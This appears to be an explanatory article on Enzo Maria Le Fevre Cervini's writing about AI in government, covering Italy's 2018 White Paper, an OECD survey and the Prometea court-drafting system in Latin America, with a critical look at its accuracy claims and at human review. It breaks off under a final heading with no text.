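# Enzo Maria Le Fevre Cervini's writing on artificial intelligence in government and public administration

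## Who Le Fevre Cervini is and what he has written on AI in government

Enzo Maria Le Fevre Cervini is an Italian official and researcher who writes about artificial intelligence (AI) in public administration. He worked for Italy's digital agency from 2017 to 2020 and then moved to the European Commission. His texts, in Italian, Spanish and English, cover chatbots that answer citizens' questions, software that speeds up court paperwork, and the records and staff training an office needs for these tools to work.

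He is the sole named author of two of these texts, a 2021 article and a 2022 report, both for CAF, the Development Bank of Latin America and the Caribbean. Most of the others are collective works, and their credits sometimes leave it unclear who did what. He appears in library catalogues and official documents as both "Le Fevre" and "Le Fevre Cervini".

### From international law to digital government

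He came to AI from international law, in which he holds a doctorate from Roma Tre University, and from research on preventing genocide and other mass atrocities. He made this move in March 2017, when he joined the Agency for Digital Italy (AgID), the government body that guides the digitalisation of Italian public administration. According to the CV he signed in January 2024, he worked there as a senior expert until March 2020.

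In an undated biography, the Italian Ministry of Defence describes Le Fevre Cervini as AgID's expert for international and European affairs. He also represented AgID as coordinator of a group on emerging technologies at the OECD (Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development). These technologies are new digital tools in government, chiefly AI and blockchain (a record shared across many computers so that no single office can alter it unnoticed). According to the biographical note under his *Can artificial intelligence improve the administration of justice?* (2021), he also reviewed the national digital-government plans of Colombia and Brazil.

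His work in Latin America grew quickly in 2019, while he was still at AgID. In August he became a visiting professor at Universidad Austral in Buenos Aires, where his subject was global AI policy. In November he became a senior researcher at IALAB, the Innovation and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory of the University of Buenos Aires law faculty. The laboratory had close ties to government. Corvalán (2020) signed *Prometea*, an article on an AI system for courts and public offices, as both IALAB's co-director and a deputy attorney general of the city.

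Le Fevre Cervini joined the European Commission, the EU's executive, as a team leader on 31 March 2020, less than three weeks after he left AgID. He became a head of sector in its Directorate-General for Informatics in July 2022 and took up the same rank in the Directorate-General for Digital Services in November 2023. A later, shorter CV (Le Fevre, 2025) lists a single post of head of sector from April 2020, but the earlier CV is the better source for the dates. His work concerns the Commission's own systems. An undated speaker profile from RegHorizon, a conference organiser, describes him as leading initiatives on information management, AI and information architecture within the Commission's "collaborative environment", which presumably means the shared tools its staff work with.

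Since November 2019 he has also sat on the board of the Adriano Olivetti Foundation in Rome, named after the industrialist who led the Olivetti typewriter company into computers. The foundation later collaborated on one of IALAB's reports.

His teaching has also moved from law towards technology. He has taught international law and diplomacy at LUISS University in Rome since 2009. He has since taught digital governance in the engineering department of the University of Tuscia, and in September 2023 he took up a post on a master's programme in the ethical governance of AI at the Pontifical University of Salamanca. From October 2021 to October 2022 he took AI4GOV, a master's degree in AI for public services, at the Polytechnic University of Madrid. By the time he took the course, he had already worked on Italy's White Paper and the OECD's survey, and CAF released his report on the courts about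 two months before it ended.

### The texts, 2018 to 2023

The order below follows the dates in his 2024 CV, except for the White Paper, which is not in the CV's list of publications.

- 2018. The Agency for Digital Italy's *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence at the service of citizens* (2018) is a policy document by the agency's task force on AI, with an Italian and an English version. Le Fevre Cervini is a named contributor. The credits list him among 31 staff of the agency and of the Department for Public Administration, separately from a coordination board of 30 outside and official experts. (The staff list closes with "Zanzabot", apparently a chatbot.) CAF calls him one of the authors and the Italian Ministry of Defence one of the drafters, but nothing in the credits ties him to a particular chapter.
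- 2019. With Barbara Ubaldi and others, he is a co-author of the OECD working paper *State of the Art in the Use of Emerging Technologies in the Public Sector*, written in English.
- 2019 and 2020. *Artificial Intelligence and work* and *Artificial Intelligence LATAM Book 2020* are two publications that IALAB hosts on its website. He lists both by English titles and gives neither co-authors nor a role, so his share in them is unclear.
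- 2020. "Prometea experience. Using AI to optimize public institutions" is an article in *CERIDAP*, an Italian journal of administrative law. He lists it among his articles, again without saying whether he had co-authors. It is easy to confuse with the article that Corvalán published on the same system in the same year, in a different journal.
- 2021. *Proposte per una Strategia italiana per l'intelligenza artificiale* ("Proposals for an Italian strategy for AI") is a policy document in Italian on the website of the ministry responsible for industry. The year is the one in his CV, where he states no role. That is enough to connect him with the proposals and too little to attribute any one of them to him.
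- 2021. *Can artificial intelligence improve the administration of justice?* is a short article that CAF published on its website in August, available in English. Le Fevre Cervini signed it alone.
- 2022. Le Fevre Cervini's *Uso estratégico de datos e inteligencia artificial en la justicia. Informe 6* (2022), or "Strategic use of data and artificial intelligence in justice", is a research report in Spanish, which CAF commissioned and published in August. He is its only named author. CAF's catalogue also holds a brief with almost the same title and no author beside it, and that brief is a separate item.
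- 2023. *ChatGPT vs GPT-4*, with the subtitle "¿Imperfecto por diseño?" ("Imperfect by design?"), is an 85-page report in Spanish. IALAB hosts it, and the Olivetti Foundation appears as a collaborator. Corvalán, Estevez and colleagues (2023), in *ChatGPT vs GPT-4*, shared the direction of the work among five people: Juan Gustavo Corvalán, Elsa Estevez, Le Fevre Cervini, Débora Schapira and Gerardo Simari. He is therefore a co-director, which is a different thing from having written a given page.

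In 2023 he also co-wrote the fifth chapter of a Spanish-language book on the metaverse, Web3 and gaming, which is only loosely related to AI in government.

There is little on record from 2024 to 2026. His 2025 CV has no list of publications. His RegHorizon profile must date from after October 2023, since it gives his post in Digital Services. It lists his research interests as the governance of emerging technologies, the digital transformation of the public sector and AI ethics, and identifies him as a speaker but does not record anything he said. The Commission has published a great deal on AI in the same years, but those documents set out the institution's policy and cannot be used to infer a head of sector's own opinions.

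Several of these texts come from bodies with a stake in the outcome. AgID wrote its White Paper to ease the adoption of AI in Italian offices, and CAF asked for a study with recommendations for more efficient courts. Le Fevre Cervini was an AgID official when he worked on the White Paper and a Commission official when he wrote the CAF study. Claims about results therefore need checking against evidence from people who had no part in the projects. The advice may still be right, and an insider may well know better than an outside critic why a project stalls.

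### The basic concepts, in one benefit application

Most of the vocabulary in these texts fits into one ordinary case. Suppose a woman applies for a housing benefit, and the law grants it to anyone who earns less than €1,400 a month. (The case and its figures are invented.)

The simplest program for the job applies a fixed rule. It compares her monthly income with 1,400 and returns yes or no. A person wrote the rule, anyone can read it, and the same income always gives the same answer. Offices have run software of this kind for decades, and many people would hesitate to call it AI.

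Fixed rules can still go badly wrong. Suppose the office only has her income for the whole year, €18,000, and divides it by twelve to get €1,500 a month. The program then refuses her. But she earned all of it between January and June, at €3,000 a month, then lost her job and now has no income. Australia's social security agency made this sort of mistake on a large scale between 2015 and 2019, in the scheme known as Robodebt. Without using machine learning, the agency averaged people's annual income, compared the average with what they had reported each fortnight, and demanded repayment where the two differed.

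A system that learns from past cases works differently. The office gives it, say, 50,000 old applications with the decision in each, and the software adjusts a large set of numerical weights until its outputs match those decisions as closely as possible. It then gives each new application a score, perhaps a 0.82 chance of refusal, based on a rule that nobody wrote down.

Such a system learns what the office did, which may differ from what the law required. If officials used to refuse people from one district more readily, the system will too. Deleting the district from the files may not help much, because a landlord's name or a child's school can reveal it. If the office trains the system to find fraud, the training data only identifies fraud in the files somebody chose to investigate, so the system partly learns where investigators used to look.

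Either kind of program can prepare a decision or make one. A program that gathers her records, checks that the form is complete and proposes "refuse" to an official, who then signs, is preparing the decision. If the refusal goes out without an official's involvement, the program has made the decision. "Algorithmic decision-making" here covers both. In 2018 the Agency for Digital Italy also distinguished between programs that help an administration decide and programs that decide alone, and raised the problem of legal responsibility for both.

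In practice, it is hard to separate preparing a decision from making it. An official who must sign 200 proposals in a seven-hour day has about two minutes for each, and after a few weeks of mostly sensible proposals may stop reading them. The program that was meant only to prepare decisions is then in effect making them. Italian legislation doesn't settle where preparation ends and decision begins. Galetta and D'Ancona (2026), in a study of automated administrative decisions, found that Italy has no rule that defines an algorithmic decision or one made with AI. The general law on administrative procedure only tells authorities to use automated tools for efficiency.

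Data governance means the rules, roles and quality checks by which an organisation collects, keeps, shares and uses its data. For the woman's application, it covers mundane but decisive details: who enters her income, whether the figure is for a month or a year, who corrects it when she loses her job, and which other offices may see it. Le Fevre Cervini called data governance the "oxygen of automation". The image is more his circle's than his own, since Corvalán also called data governance the oxygen of AI.

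A related concept is interoperability, the ability of different offices' systems to exchange data and use it. Using the data is the hard part, because the tax agency may successfully send the benefits office a yearly total when that office needs a monthly figure. Programmers often work around such a mismatch with a fix like the division by twelve that made the woman's application fail.

Human oversight is the power of a responsible person to check, correct or stop an AI system. To exercise that power rather than just sign the letter, the official needs to see the payslips as well as the score, have time to read them, and be able to overrule the program without having to justify every departure to a manager. A more senior person also needs to be able to switch the system off if refusals suddenly double. Le Fevre Cervini asked for human control over the whole life of a system, from design to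 use, because some of this has to be settled before the first application arrives.

Explainability is the degree to which people can be told why a system gave a particular result. A result from the fixed rule is easy to explain: "Your income is €1,500 and the limit is €1,400." The woman can see at once that the figure is wrong and say so. With the learned system, the explanation may be that several hundred small weights added up to 0.82. Specialists can estimate which of them mattered most, but "your rental history contributed 0.11" gives her little to appeal against. There can also be a legal obstacle. The Agency for Digital Italy noted that the public's claim to know how an algorithm works may conflict with its makers' copyright.

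Language models, the AI systems behind tools such as ChatGPT, are trained on large amounts of text to produce text, and they complicate this last point. An office could use one to write the woman's refusal letter, and the letter would probably be clear and polite and give a reason. But the reason would be whatever made the letter plausible, and unless somebody had checked it against the file, it might not be the actual reason for the refusal.

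## Italy's White Paper and the OECD survey of 20 countries, 2017 to 2020

Italian officials took up these questions before language models could write letters well enough to be useful. In March 2018, the Agency for Digital Italy's AI task force completed a White Paper. One of its examples was Borbot, a virtual assistant on the Facebook page of the Royal Palace of Caserta, which handled about 20,000 exchanges with visitors in a month.

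The task force started from the fact that only 13% of Italian citizens used online public services, against a European average of 30%, even though Italy ranked high in the EU for the number it offered. In 2017 the government had approved a three-year plan for public IT, and the task force wanted AI to build on that plan's shared databases, digital identity and online payments.

### How the task force drafted the White Paper

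The task force put a draft of the White Paper online for public comment from 13 February to 12 March 2018. Readers could annotate individual paragraphs, post in a forum, send an email or submit a recommendation through a form. According to the Agency for Digital Italy, more than 100 comments and contributions arrived, and many of them went into the text. The final version is dated March 2018, so there were less than three weeks to incorporate them. The task force gave no breakdown of who had commented, and people who comment on a government paper about AI are unlikely to be typical users of a benefits office.

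Le Fevre Cervini, then at the agency, is one of many named contributors, so the positions below belong to the task force.

It organised them as nine "challenges": ethics, technology, skills, data, the legal context, managing the transition, inequality, measuring impact, and "the human being". The last is about public understanding, which the task force thought artists and designers could help with.

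### Data, skills and errors

The task force's discussion of data began with labelling. A system that learns from examples often needs people to label each one first. This is slow, and two clerks may label the same case differently, in which case the system learns the inconsistency. Much of what Italian offices knew was also scattered across separate archives or existed only in employees' memories. The Agency for Digital Italy wanted offices to check the quality of data when someone first records it, and to adopt shared vocabularies so that a term means the same thing everywhere. In the housing-benefit case, "income" would then mean monthly income in both offices or yearly income in both. The agency also wanted anyone building a useful service to have equal access to public data.

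The task force advised training officials and managers as well as technicians. It conceded that the state could not match private salaries for specialists, but said the state needed enough knowledge of its own to avoid depending on suppliers. Some of the assumptions behind this advice are now out of date. The task force expected AI to manage only "rather simple tasks", probably for many years, and reprinted a survey in which researchers predicted that AI would be able to write a high-school essay in 2026, though ChatGPT could do so in 2022. The concern about suppliers has held up much better, since few public bodies could build such a model themselves.

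The White Paper's discussion of responsibility for errors consists mostly of questions. If an AI system harms someone, the producer, the owner or the user might be liable. The task force thought designers could be held responsible for design faults but not for behaviour caused by inadequate training data, and it did not settle who would be responsible for that behaviour. It also foresaw that decision makers might blame the algorithm for their own mistakes.

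The task force was firmer about explanations, saying that people should be able to understand how a result was reached well enough to recognise a calculation error and have it corrected. It cited a 2017 ruling by the regional administrative court in Rome, which had established a right of access to algorithms that authorities use in administrative work. Such access would help the woman in the benefit case far more if a fixed rule had produced the decision than if a learned system had.

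The White Paper includes a short story about Giulia, a ministry employee of the future. Software summarises her questionnaires and a robot helps her daughter with maths. Then her father, Tommaso, is diagnosed with cancer. The computer estimates his chance of recovery after surgery at below 30%, and the hospital declines to operate because its algorithms rate the treatment as too expensive for so low a chance. No doctor in the story takes responsibility for the refusal, and nobody offers the family an appeal. Elsewhere the Agency for Digital Italy insisted that AI should support human judgement and never replace it, but the story is a better guide to what can go wrong, because the software supplies only an estimate, yet that estimate determines whether Tommaso is treated.

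### Unequal access

The task force distinguished two dangers. A system may discriminate, for instance because its training data reflect old prejudices, or it may work well for those who can use it but leave everyone else with a slower service. The Agency for Digital Italy illustrated the second danger with figures on broadband access: 90.7% of families with a child had a connection, but only 20.7% of families with members over 65 did. It argued that the quickest and simplest ways to reach an office should not be reserved for people with the right education and equipment.

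The White Paper proposed making the tools simple and accessible. That helps people who find a form confusing, but not those without an internet connection. None of its ten recommendations requires an office to keep a counter or a telephone line open.

### Buying from private firms and start-ups

The procurement advice is fairly conventional. Before deciding to sign a contract, an administration should compare what the market offers and, if necessary, consult suppliers. Its tender should define precisely what the system must do and which laws it must comply with. The administration need not commission a new system, since other governments may already use a suitable one.

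The Agency for Digital Italy favoured pre-commercial procurement for problems with no ready solution. In this kind of procurement, a public body buys research and development instead of a finished product, so start-ups and small businesses can compete without an established product to sell. The agency's example was a contract for virtual- and augmented-reality tools for people with autism. It also proposed closer ties between research, business accelerators and innovation hubs, and an investment plan under which administrations would publish problems and invite firms to solve them.

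The White Paper also warns that promises of efficiency or lower taxes can mislead, because the price of a system includes maintaining it, checking its results and training the people who use it. An administration that skimps on these, it says, will "only help finance the private sector, with the illusion of helping people". The task force also feared that a shortage of Italian-language data and expertise would leave the country dependent on a few suppliers with monopoly power, so it recommended public funding for digital dictionaries and annotated Italian texts under open licences, which any firm could use.

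The recommendations do not cover what happens when a contract ends. An office that changes supplier needs to know whether it keeps the trained system, the labelled data and the records of past decisions. Without them, it may be unable in practice to choose another firm.

### The evidence behind the recommendations

The White Paper includes some impressive results. In Trento, a project called Simpatico added software to the city's online services to simplify official language. The Agency for Digital Italy reported that the time to accept a request fell by 40%, while requests for further information and the total time to complete an online claim fell by half. These figures came from "an initial evaluation", and the White Paper does not give the number of users or the method of comparison. In a trial with 22 patients, a system for monitoring people with chronic lung disease reportedly recognised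 dangerous events better than medical experts did. A teaching platform that adjusts exercises to a child's mood was tested with just under 100 pupils.

All this justified running larger trials, but not expecting the same savings across a ministry. The task force seems to have known this. It wrote that public administrations did not measure the effects of their policies often enough because they lacked money or competent assessors.

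Four of the ten recommendations call for things that no single office could provide:

- a national platform for sharing labelled data and computing power, and for testing systems openly before offices use them
- the Italian-language resources
- a National Competence Centre to predict and measure the social and economic effects of AI in government
- a second centre, bringing several disciplines together, for ethical questions

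The others cover staff training and certification, the investment plan, cooperation with business, personalised services, security, and publishing technical details, such as a neural network's parameters, so that outsiders can reproduce and check results.

The Agency for Digital Italy advised individual offices that AI does not suit every problem, so they should first work out which process AI could improve, then set a budget, clean up the data and start with a small pilot. This is sensible, but the task force did not explain how to decide whether to expand a pilot or close it.

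### The OECD survey

While it worked on the White Paper, the agency also led an international group on the same subject. In October 2018, the group presented a report on AI and blockchain in public administration at an OECD meeting of digital-government officials in Seoul. According to AgID's *Emerging Technologies in the PA* (2018), the report examined the policies of 19 countries and the European Commission and mapped their first strategies, investments and best practices.

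The published version, *State of the art in the use of emerging technologies*, appeared in September 2019. In it, Ubaldi, Le Fevre and colleagues (2019) drew on evidence from 20 countries and called their findings "first results". Mexico was in the 2018 group but is missing from the list that Le Fevre Cervini gave later, which adds Greece and Latvia. Five of the 20 countries on his list are Latin American: Argentina, Chile, Colombia, Panama and Uruguay. The sample consists of governments that chose to take part, and it does not include the United States, Germany, France or Japan.

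In his LinkedIn post *The state of the art in the use of emerging technologies*, Le Fevre Cervini wrote that he had coordinated the two years of work on the paper and that colleagues in the participating governments had supported the drafting. The OECD then "took the first draft and made this a mature document". At least four of the paper's eight authors (Barbara Ubaldi, Le Fevre Cervini, Elisa Petrucci and Claudio Biancalana) are also credited in the Italian White Paper, so the two texts are hardly independent opinions where they agree.

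The OECD has since used the 2019 paper as a source, above all in a study of Latin America and the Caribbean. It cited the paper, along with another source, for the finding that administrations mainly used AI to automate simple tasks and guide decisions. *The Strategic and Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Public Sector* also repeats the paper's finding that strong support from senior leaders, including politicians, was the most important factor in helping adoption.

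Argentina, one of the national cases, had set up an AI Innovation Hub to carry out public-sector projects, with thematic groups under a steering body that defined goals and ways to measure progress. This was close to what the Italian task force had recommended. But when the OECD returned to Argentina for the regional study, the national AI strategy, which the president's office had developed, was no longer on official websites and no longer seemed to be a priority, although officials maintained that it was still in effect. Mexico's 2018 strategy had also disappeared from government sites after a change of administration. Colombia had done more to protect its plan, with a policy instrument that had the president's backing, secured funding and assigned responsibility for carrying it out.

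These cases support the finding about leaders but also complicate it, because an election can end a programme that depends mainly on support from the top. Colombia's approach may last longer, but its AI office was also in the presidency.

The people who answer such surveys usually work in a central digital agency, and their projects depend on ministers' support. They can readily tell when that support is missing, but they are less able to see how a clerk in a regional office uses the software. In a 2020 survey for its regional study, the OECD asked digital agencies whether senior leaders clearly supported AI, and more than half of the countries agreed. Some officials may have found it awkward to say that their own superiors did not.

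Answers from governments are good evidence that a strategy exists, that some body is in charge, or that officials consider a project worth presenting abroad, but poor evidence of whether a tool works, how many offices use it, or how many projects have been dropped without announcement. In *Implementation challenges that hinder the strategic use of AI in government*, the OECD later acknowledged that governments are somewhat more likely to report projects already in use, and that it tends to select such projects itself because more information about them is public. It had collected 200 cases across 11 functions of government, and warned in *Trends and early lessons from the use of AI* that findings from them do not generalise to government AI as a whole. The same caution surely applies to a smaller exercise in 2019.

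In his post, Le Fevre Cervini described the paper as a record of experiments and pilots, and the public sector's role as not yet mature.

### The recommendations in 2026

*Adopting and governing AI in government*, a chapter of the OECD's 2026 Digital Government Outlook, reports that most member countries improved or maintained their AI maturity between 2023 and 2025. Germany and the United States did not take part. Estonia, France, Korea and the United Kingdom stayed consistently high, and all of them except France had belonged to the group that AgID led. The measure covers oversight and transparency as well as how far governments use AI. But it again relies on governments' own answers, and the countries that "improved or maintained" their maturity include those that made no progress.

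Many public-sector AI projects have still not become working services. The OECD reported that 58% of the nearly 1,500 EU projects in the European Commission's collection were still planned, in development or in a pilot phase. The Italian task force's advice to start small was sound, but a government can follow it and end up with many small projects that have not progressed beyond the early stages.

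Italian law now settles who is responsible for decisions made with AI, which the White Paper did not. Article 14 of Law 132 of 2025 allows public administrations to use AI only as an aid to their decisions, and makes the human decision maker solely responsible for the result. Administrations must also let the people affected know how the system works, and keep its use traceable. Officials can no longer blame the algorithm, as the task force wanted. But the official with 200 proposals to sign in a day is now responsible for all of them and has no more time to read them.

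Under the same article, administrations must train their staff using the money and people they already have. The task force had called for substantial investment in human capital. The OECD reported in *Progress in Implementing the European Union Coordinated Plan on Artificial Intelligence* that the government's bill, which became the law, set aside up to €1 billion for equity investments in AI, cybersecurity and related sectors.

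## AI in Latin American courts, 2019 to 2022

Le Fevre Cervini's two texts for CAF are about courts in Latin America. When he joined IALAB in November 2019, the laboratory already had a well-known AI system in this field, Prometea, which it had developed in 2017 with the Public Prosecutor's Office of the City of Buenos Aires. Prometea predicts how a case should end and drafts the matching document. In the office's housing cases, prosecutors advise the court and do not charge anyone, so a typical document is a legal opinion on whether the city must house a family.

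### How Prometea handles a file

Corvalán described the procedure in his 2020 article. For a prediction, it runs roughly as follows:

1. An official opens a chat window and enters the case number.
2. Prometea searches more than 300,000 documents on online portals for the lower courts' rulings in that case.
3. It compares those rulings with its own database. The team had started this database with more than 2,400 judgments and 1,400 of the office's earlier opinions, sorted by topic and subtopic.
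4. If it finds earlier cases that match, it looks up how they ended and proposes the same solution. This takes less than 20 seconds.
5. It drafts the opinion. Where it lacks a piece of information, the official supplies it.
6. A prosecutor reads the draft and decides whether to use it.

The matching depends heavily on keywords. Lawyers read old files and pick out phrases that tend to accompany a particular outcome. The software then suggests more phrases, which the lawyers accept, improve or reject. A technician can trace each result step by step, so Corvalán maintained that Prometea contains no "black boxes". That is an advantage over a score made up of several hundred weights, but the trace shows only which phrases produced the match. Someone still has to read both files to tell a family that the city refuses to house whether the old case resembled theirs in the legally relevant facts.

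### The claimed savings

Corvalán reported large savings in several institutions:

| Task | Without Prometea | With Prometea |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 opinions on housing rights | 174 days | 45 days |
| Rulings ordering a forced sale for unpaid tax | 255 a month | 1,440 a month |
| 6,000 corrections at the city's civil registry | 8 months | 2 months |
| One resolution at the Inter-American Court of Human Rights | at least 1 hour | 4 minutes |
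| One set of tender specifications | 2 hours | 1 minute |
| Selecting urgent cases at Colombia's Constitutional Court | 96 days | 2 minutes |

Corvalán did not say which of these figures came from working systems and which came from proofs of concept, or explain how they were measured. The figures are the developers' own, since he helped run both the laboratory and the prosecutor's office.

The OECD's *AI use cases in LAC governments*, a chapter of a 2022 study, repeats the figures of 174 and 45 days without saying who measured them. It calls the opinions "indictments", which must be a translation error. The OECD is not a fully independent check on these figures. The acknowledgements in the Spanish edition of the whole study, OECD/CAF's *Uso estratégico y responsable de la inteligencia artificial en el sector público* (2022), thank CAF's directorate for digital innovation in the state for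 guidance and expertise, and the same directorate ran the project for which Le Fevre Cervini wrote. The OECD's later caution that governments tend to report projects already in use applies to Prometea as well.

According to the OECD, Prometea helped to resolve 658 cases on housing, work and disability rights between October 2017 and mid-2020, or about 20 a month. At the advertised speed of 1,000 opinions in 45 working days, the office could have drafted opinions in all of them in about six weeks. The advertised speed therefore describes what the system could do with a large stack of similar files, which the office may rarely have had.

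At 20 seconds each, 1,000 predictions take less than six hours of the 45 days. Nearly all the remaining time is presumably human work, such as filling gaps and checking drafts, which a faster computer would not shorten.

### How accurate was it?

Corvalán claimed a 96% success rate for predictions in cases on housing, education and work. The OECD reports that prosecutors reached the same conclusion as the system in 90% of 149 housing opinions. They disagreed with it in about 15, so at least some prosecutors were willing to overrule it. But the agreement rate is weak evidence of accuracy, because prosecutors may have seen the system's answer before reaching their own.

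The most detailed evidence concerns a version for traffic accidents, which assessed whether the defendant had caused the damage or whether something, such as the victim's own fault, had broken the causal link. The team worked with 400 rulings. In its first test, 81.4% of answers were correct, and after more work on the keywords the rate rose to 96.5%, or 83 of 86 cases. Corvalán wrote that the 400 rulings served different purposes at different stages, but did not say that the 86 were new to the system. If they were not, the result partly measures how well the team had fitted its keywords to cases it had already read.

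The team then ran Prometea on 18 real files. It finished in four minutes and got 17 right, which Corvalán presented as a success rate of 94.4%. Two of the 17 were not traffic cases, and the software correctly passed them to a person. It made predictions for the other 16 files and got 15 right, in each case predicting that the causal link was unbroken. A program that always gave this answer would also have got at least 15 of the 16 right.

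Prometea did worse in a larger test on 258 rulings from the City of Buenos Aires, getting 73.3% correct. Corvalán still called the result very positive, saying that Prometea had not trained on rulings from the City, although earlier in the article he had listed the City among the main sources of the training set. He expected more training to lift the rate above 90%. By his count, the causal link was unbroken in 90.7% of the City's traffic cases, so if the 258 were typical, always answering "unbroken" would have scored about 91%.

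Such a program would be useless, because it would never find a broken link. A judge needs to know how many of the broken links Prometea found and how many working links it wrongly reported as broken, and Corvalán gave neither number.

### Objections in Colombia

Colombia's Constitutional Court receives more than 2,000 *tutelas* a day. Anyone can file one of these petitions to ask for immediate protection of a fundamental right, and the court selects some of them to set precedents. According to the OECD, a person takes about 36 minutes to read and analyse one. At that rate, a day's petitions would take about 1,200 hours, so people would not read them all even if the court used AI.

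In early 2019 the court launched PretorIA, an adaptation of Prometea that searches the petitions for set criteria and reports its findings to the judges. Civil society groups objected that it was opaque and might conflict with Colombian law on data protection and transparency. After several discussions the court changed the project, and in mid-2020 it launched a version that sorts texts by topic without using neural networks. The OECD describes the new version as fully explainable. If the first version did use neural networks, that is hard to reconcile with Corvalán's statement that Prometea never uses algorithms that nobody can trace.

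Critics of the Argentine system raised similar doubts about explanations and due process. They also asked how far developers, as well as judges, should be held responsible for mistakes, and whether bias in the training data or design might affect results. Corvalán replied to the question of responsibility that the system does not decide on its own, or that "at least, this cannot be the rule". This principle does not settle who is responsible when a prosecutor signs a faulty draft.

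### What Le Fevre Cervini argued

Le Fevre Cervini lists among his publications a 2020 article on Prometea in *CERIDAP*, which may have had co-authors. Its subtitle refers to using AI "to optimize public institutions", which places it among the favourable accounts, but the subtitle alone doesn't show what he argued. Corvalán alone made the claims in the other journal.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Work*, Corvalán, Cevasco and Le Fevre Cervini presented research by IALAB and the prosecutor's office, which was promoting Prometea at the same time. Corvalán cites the 2019 book for the view that automation in public offices takes over mechanical work and frees people for harder tasks.

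In an August 2021 article for CAF, Le Fevre Cervini wrote that many public organisations in the region still use processes and technologies from 70 years ago, and that it is very difficult to build automation on top of them. He therefore treated data governance as the basis of every AI system. Software has little to match when a court keeps half its files on paper or records the same kind of claim under three names.

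He warned that AI can increase discrimination and do disproportionate harm to marginalised communities. He proposed ensuring that the data used to train, test and run a system contain no unintended bias, error or gap. This would help if, for instance, the files from a poor district were missing, but not much if complete and correct files recorded unfair decisions, because Prometea proposes the solution that officials adopted last time. Somebody has to judge whether the old decisions were right, a legal task that cannot be left to the people who maintain the database.

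The article then lists seven requirements for trustworthy AI. Three of them are human oversight, privacy and data governance, and transparency and explainability. In a court, the other four would mean roughly this:

- Robustness and security: an incomplete file or an attack does not produce nonsense.
- Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness: the system works as well for a tenant in a poor district as for a company.
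- Social and environmental well-being: the court also considers effects outside the case, such as those on its staff.
- Accountability: an identifiable person or body answers for errors.

Le Fevre Cervini attributed the seven principles to both the OECD and the European Commission's high-level expert group. The list comes from the expert group; the OECD has its own five principles, which overlap considerably with those seven.

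He also gave five lessons from a then-forthcoming CAF study. The first is that projects should aim to make technology inclusive, and the second is that an organisation should examine itself before it designs or develops a system. The third is that staff need to learn new skills and unlearn old habits. The fourth is that the system should be easy to use and its language clear to everyone. The fifth combines two points, that people should keep control throughout the system's life and that formulas from countries with other cultures and economies may have the opposite of the desired effect.

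Le Fevre Cervini was more demanding about staff than Corvalán, his colleague at IALAB. Corvalán also wanted offices to standardise their data first and to retrain employees instead of dismissing them. But in his article on Prometea, he praised the system for producing quick results in existing processes with "very little investment in human capital". An office that relied on this claim could easily skip the self-examination and training that Le Fevre Cervini asked for.

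### The 2022 report

The full report for CAF, *Uso estratégico de datos e inteligencia artificial en la justicia* (Le Fevre Cervini, 2022), followed a year later. It covers systems of varying function and sophistication in several Latin American countries. According to CAF's abstract, Le Fevre Cervini analysed the results of these projects and what had helped or hindered them. The underlying idea of the report is an "intelligent bureaucracy" that is more transparent as well as more efficient.

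The abstract mentions three difficulties: people who work in the justice system resist change, case law has to adapt, and courts have to modernise their procedures. All three are plausible, but resistance is awkward to list as an obstacle because it can be justified. In Colombia, objections from outside the court led to a system that was easier to explain.

The report's recommendations are meant to make justice bodies' services more efficient, whereas the first lesson of the 2021 article was about inclusion. A court can pursue both aims, but if it counts only the files it completes, it will not notice when efficiency improves and inclusion does not.

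### Requirements from abroad

Warning Latin American governments against foreign "procedures or formulas" conflicts less than it seems to with giving them a list of seven requirements by European experts. The requirements describe what a system should achieve, while the warning concerns how an office achieves it. A court in Asunción and a court in Brussels can both require that a judge be able to reject a draft, but organise this quite differently. Several governments in the region have also adhered to the OECD's principles themselves.

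"Accountability" requires someone who can investigate a complaint, and "robustness" requires someone who can test the software. A court without such people can copy the list of requirements into its rules without changing anything in practice. Le Fevre Cervini did not explain how to adapt the requirements to such a court, although that is where his readers would have needed the most help.

Good evidence from his own circle supports the warning. The traffic tool's score fell from 96.5% to 73.3% when the team moved it from its original tests to the City's rulings, both within Argentina. PretorIA needed a redesign to satisfy critics in Colombia. Both cases suggest that the warning applies as much to a successful product from a neighbouring court as to a European model, even though IALAB was offering Prometea to institutions in several countries.

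### Do faster files make justice fairer?

Le Fevre Cervini ended his article by saying that automation could shorten cases, make justice more efficient and contribute to a "fairer State response" to citizens' demands. Corvalán had used very similar wording in his conclusion the year before, so this was probably a shared position at the laboratory.

There is a strong argument for it, because a family that waits 174 days for an opinion on its housing may become homeless in the meantime, and even a correct decision is of little use if it comes too late. Corvalán added that the software helps courts treat similar cases alike and gives judges more time for difficult ones.

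The value of automated drafting depends on how the drafts are checked. Suppose a court has 1,000 routine files (all figures here are invented). Drafting by hand takes 40 minutes a file, or about 667 hours. Software produces the drafts almost at once but gets 4% of them, or 40, wrong. An official who spends 15 minutes checking each draft needs 250 hours and catches 36 of the 40 errors. The court saves more than 400 hours, but four people get a wrong result.

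If the official has only two minutes for each file, the review takes 33 hours and catches 10 errors, so 30 people get a wrong result. Catching 26 more would have taken about 217 more hours, or a little over eight hours per error. That is little time compared with the importance of a family's housing, but it is an obvious thing to cut in an office with a backlog. Checking a random sample of 100 files would take even less time, 25 hours, and would give the court a rough idea of the error rate, but it would leave about 36 of the 40 errors uncorrected.

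The average can also hide large differences between groups. If 100 of the 1,000 applicants have no written lease and 20 of the 40 errors affect them, their error rate is 20%, against about 2% for everyone else. Reading those 100 files carefully would take only 25 hours. But the court can pick out those files only if its records show who has a lease, so Le Fevre Cervini is right to insist on data governance here.

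People who draft by hand also make mistakes, and if they got 6% wrong, the software with careful review would be a clear improvement. Corvalán claimed that Prometea cuts typing errors by 99%, but he gave no rate of legal errors for either method, so his figures can't be used to make this comparison.

The benefit of faster processing also depends on who was waiting. In a housing case, speed helps the person who needs a home, provided the judge does not then take months to act on the opinion. In a tax case, raising the number of forced-sale rulings from 255 to 1,440 a month mainly helps the state collect what it is owed. That may be lawful, but it is hardly fairer to a debtor whose file contains a mistake. Faster processing makes justice fairer when the delay itself was causing harm and the court spends part of the time it saves on checking for mistakes.

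### The same conditions in 2025 and 2026

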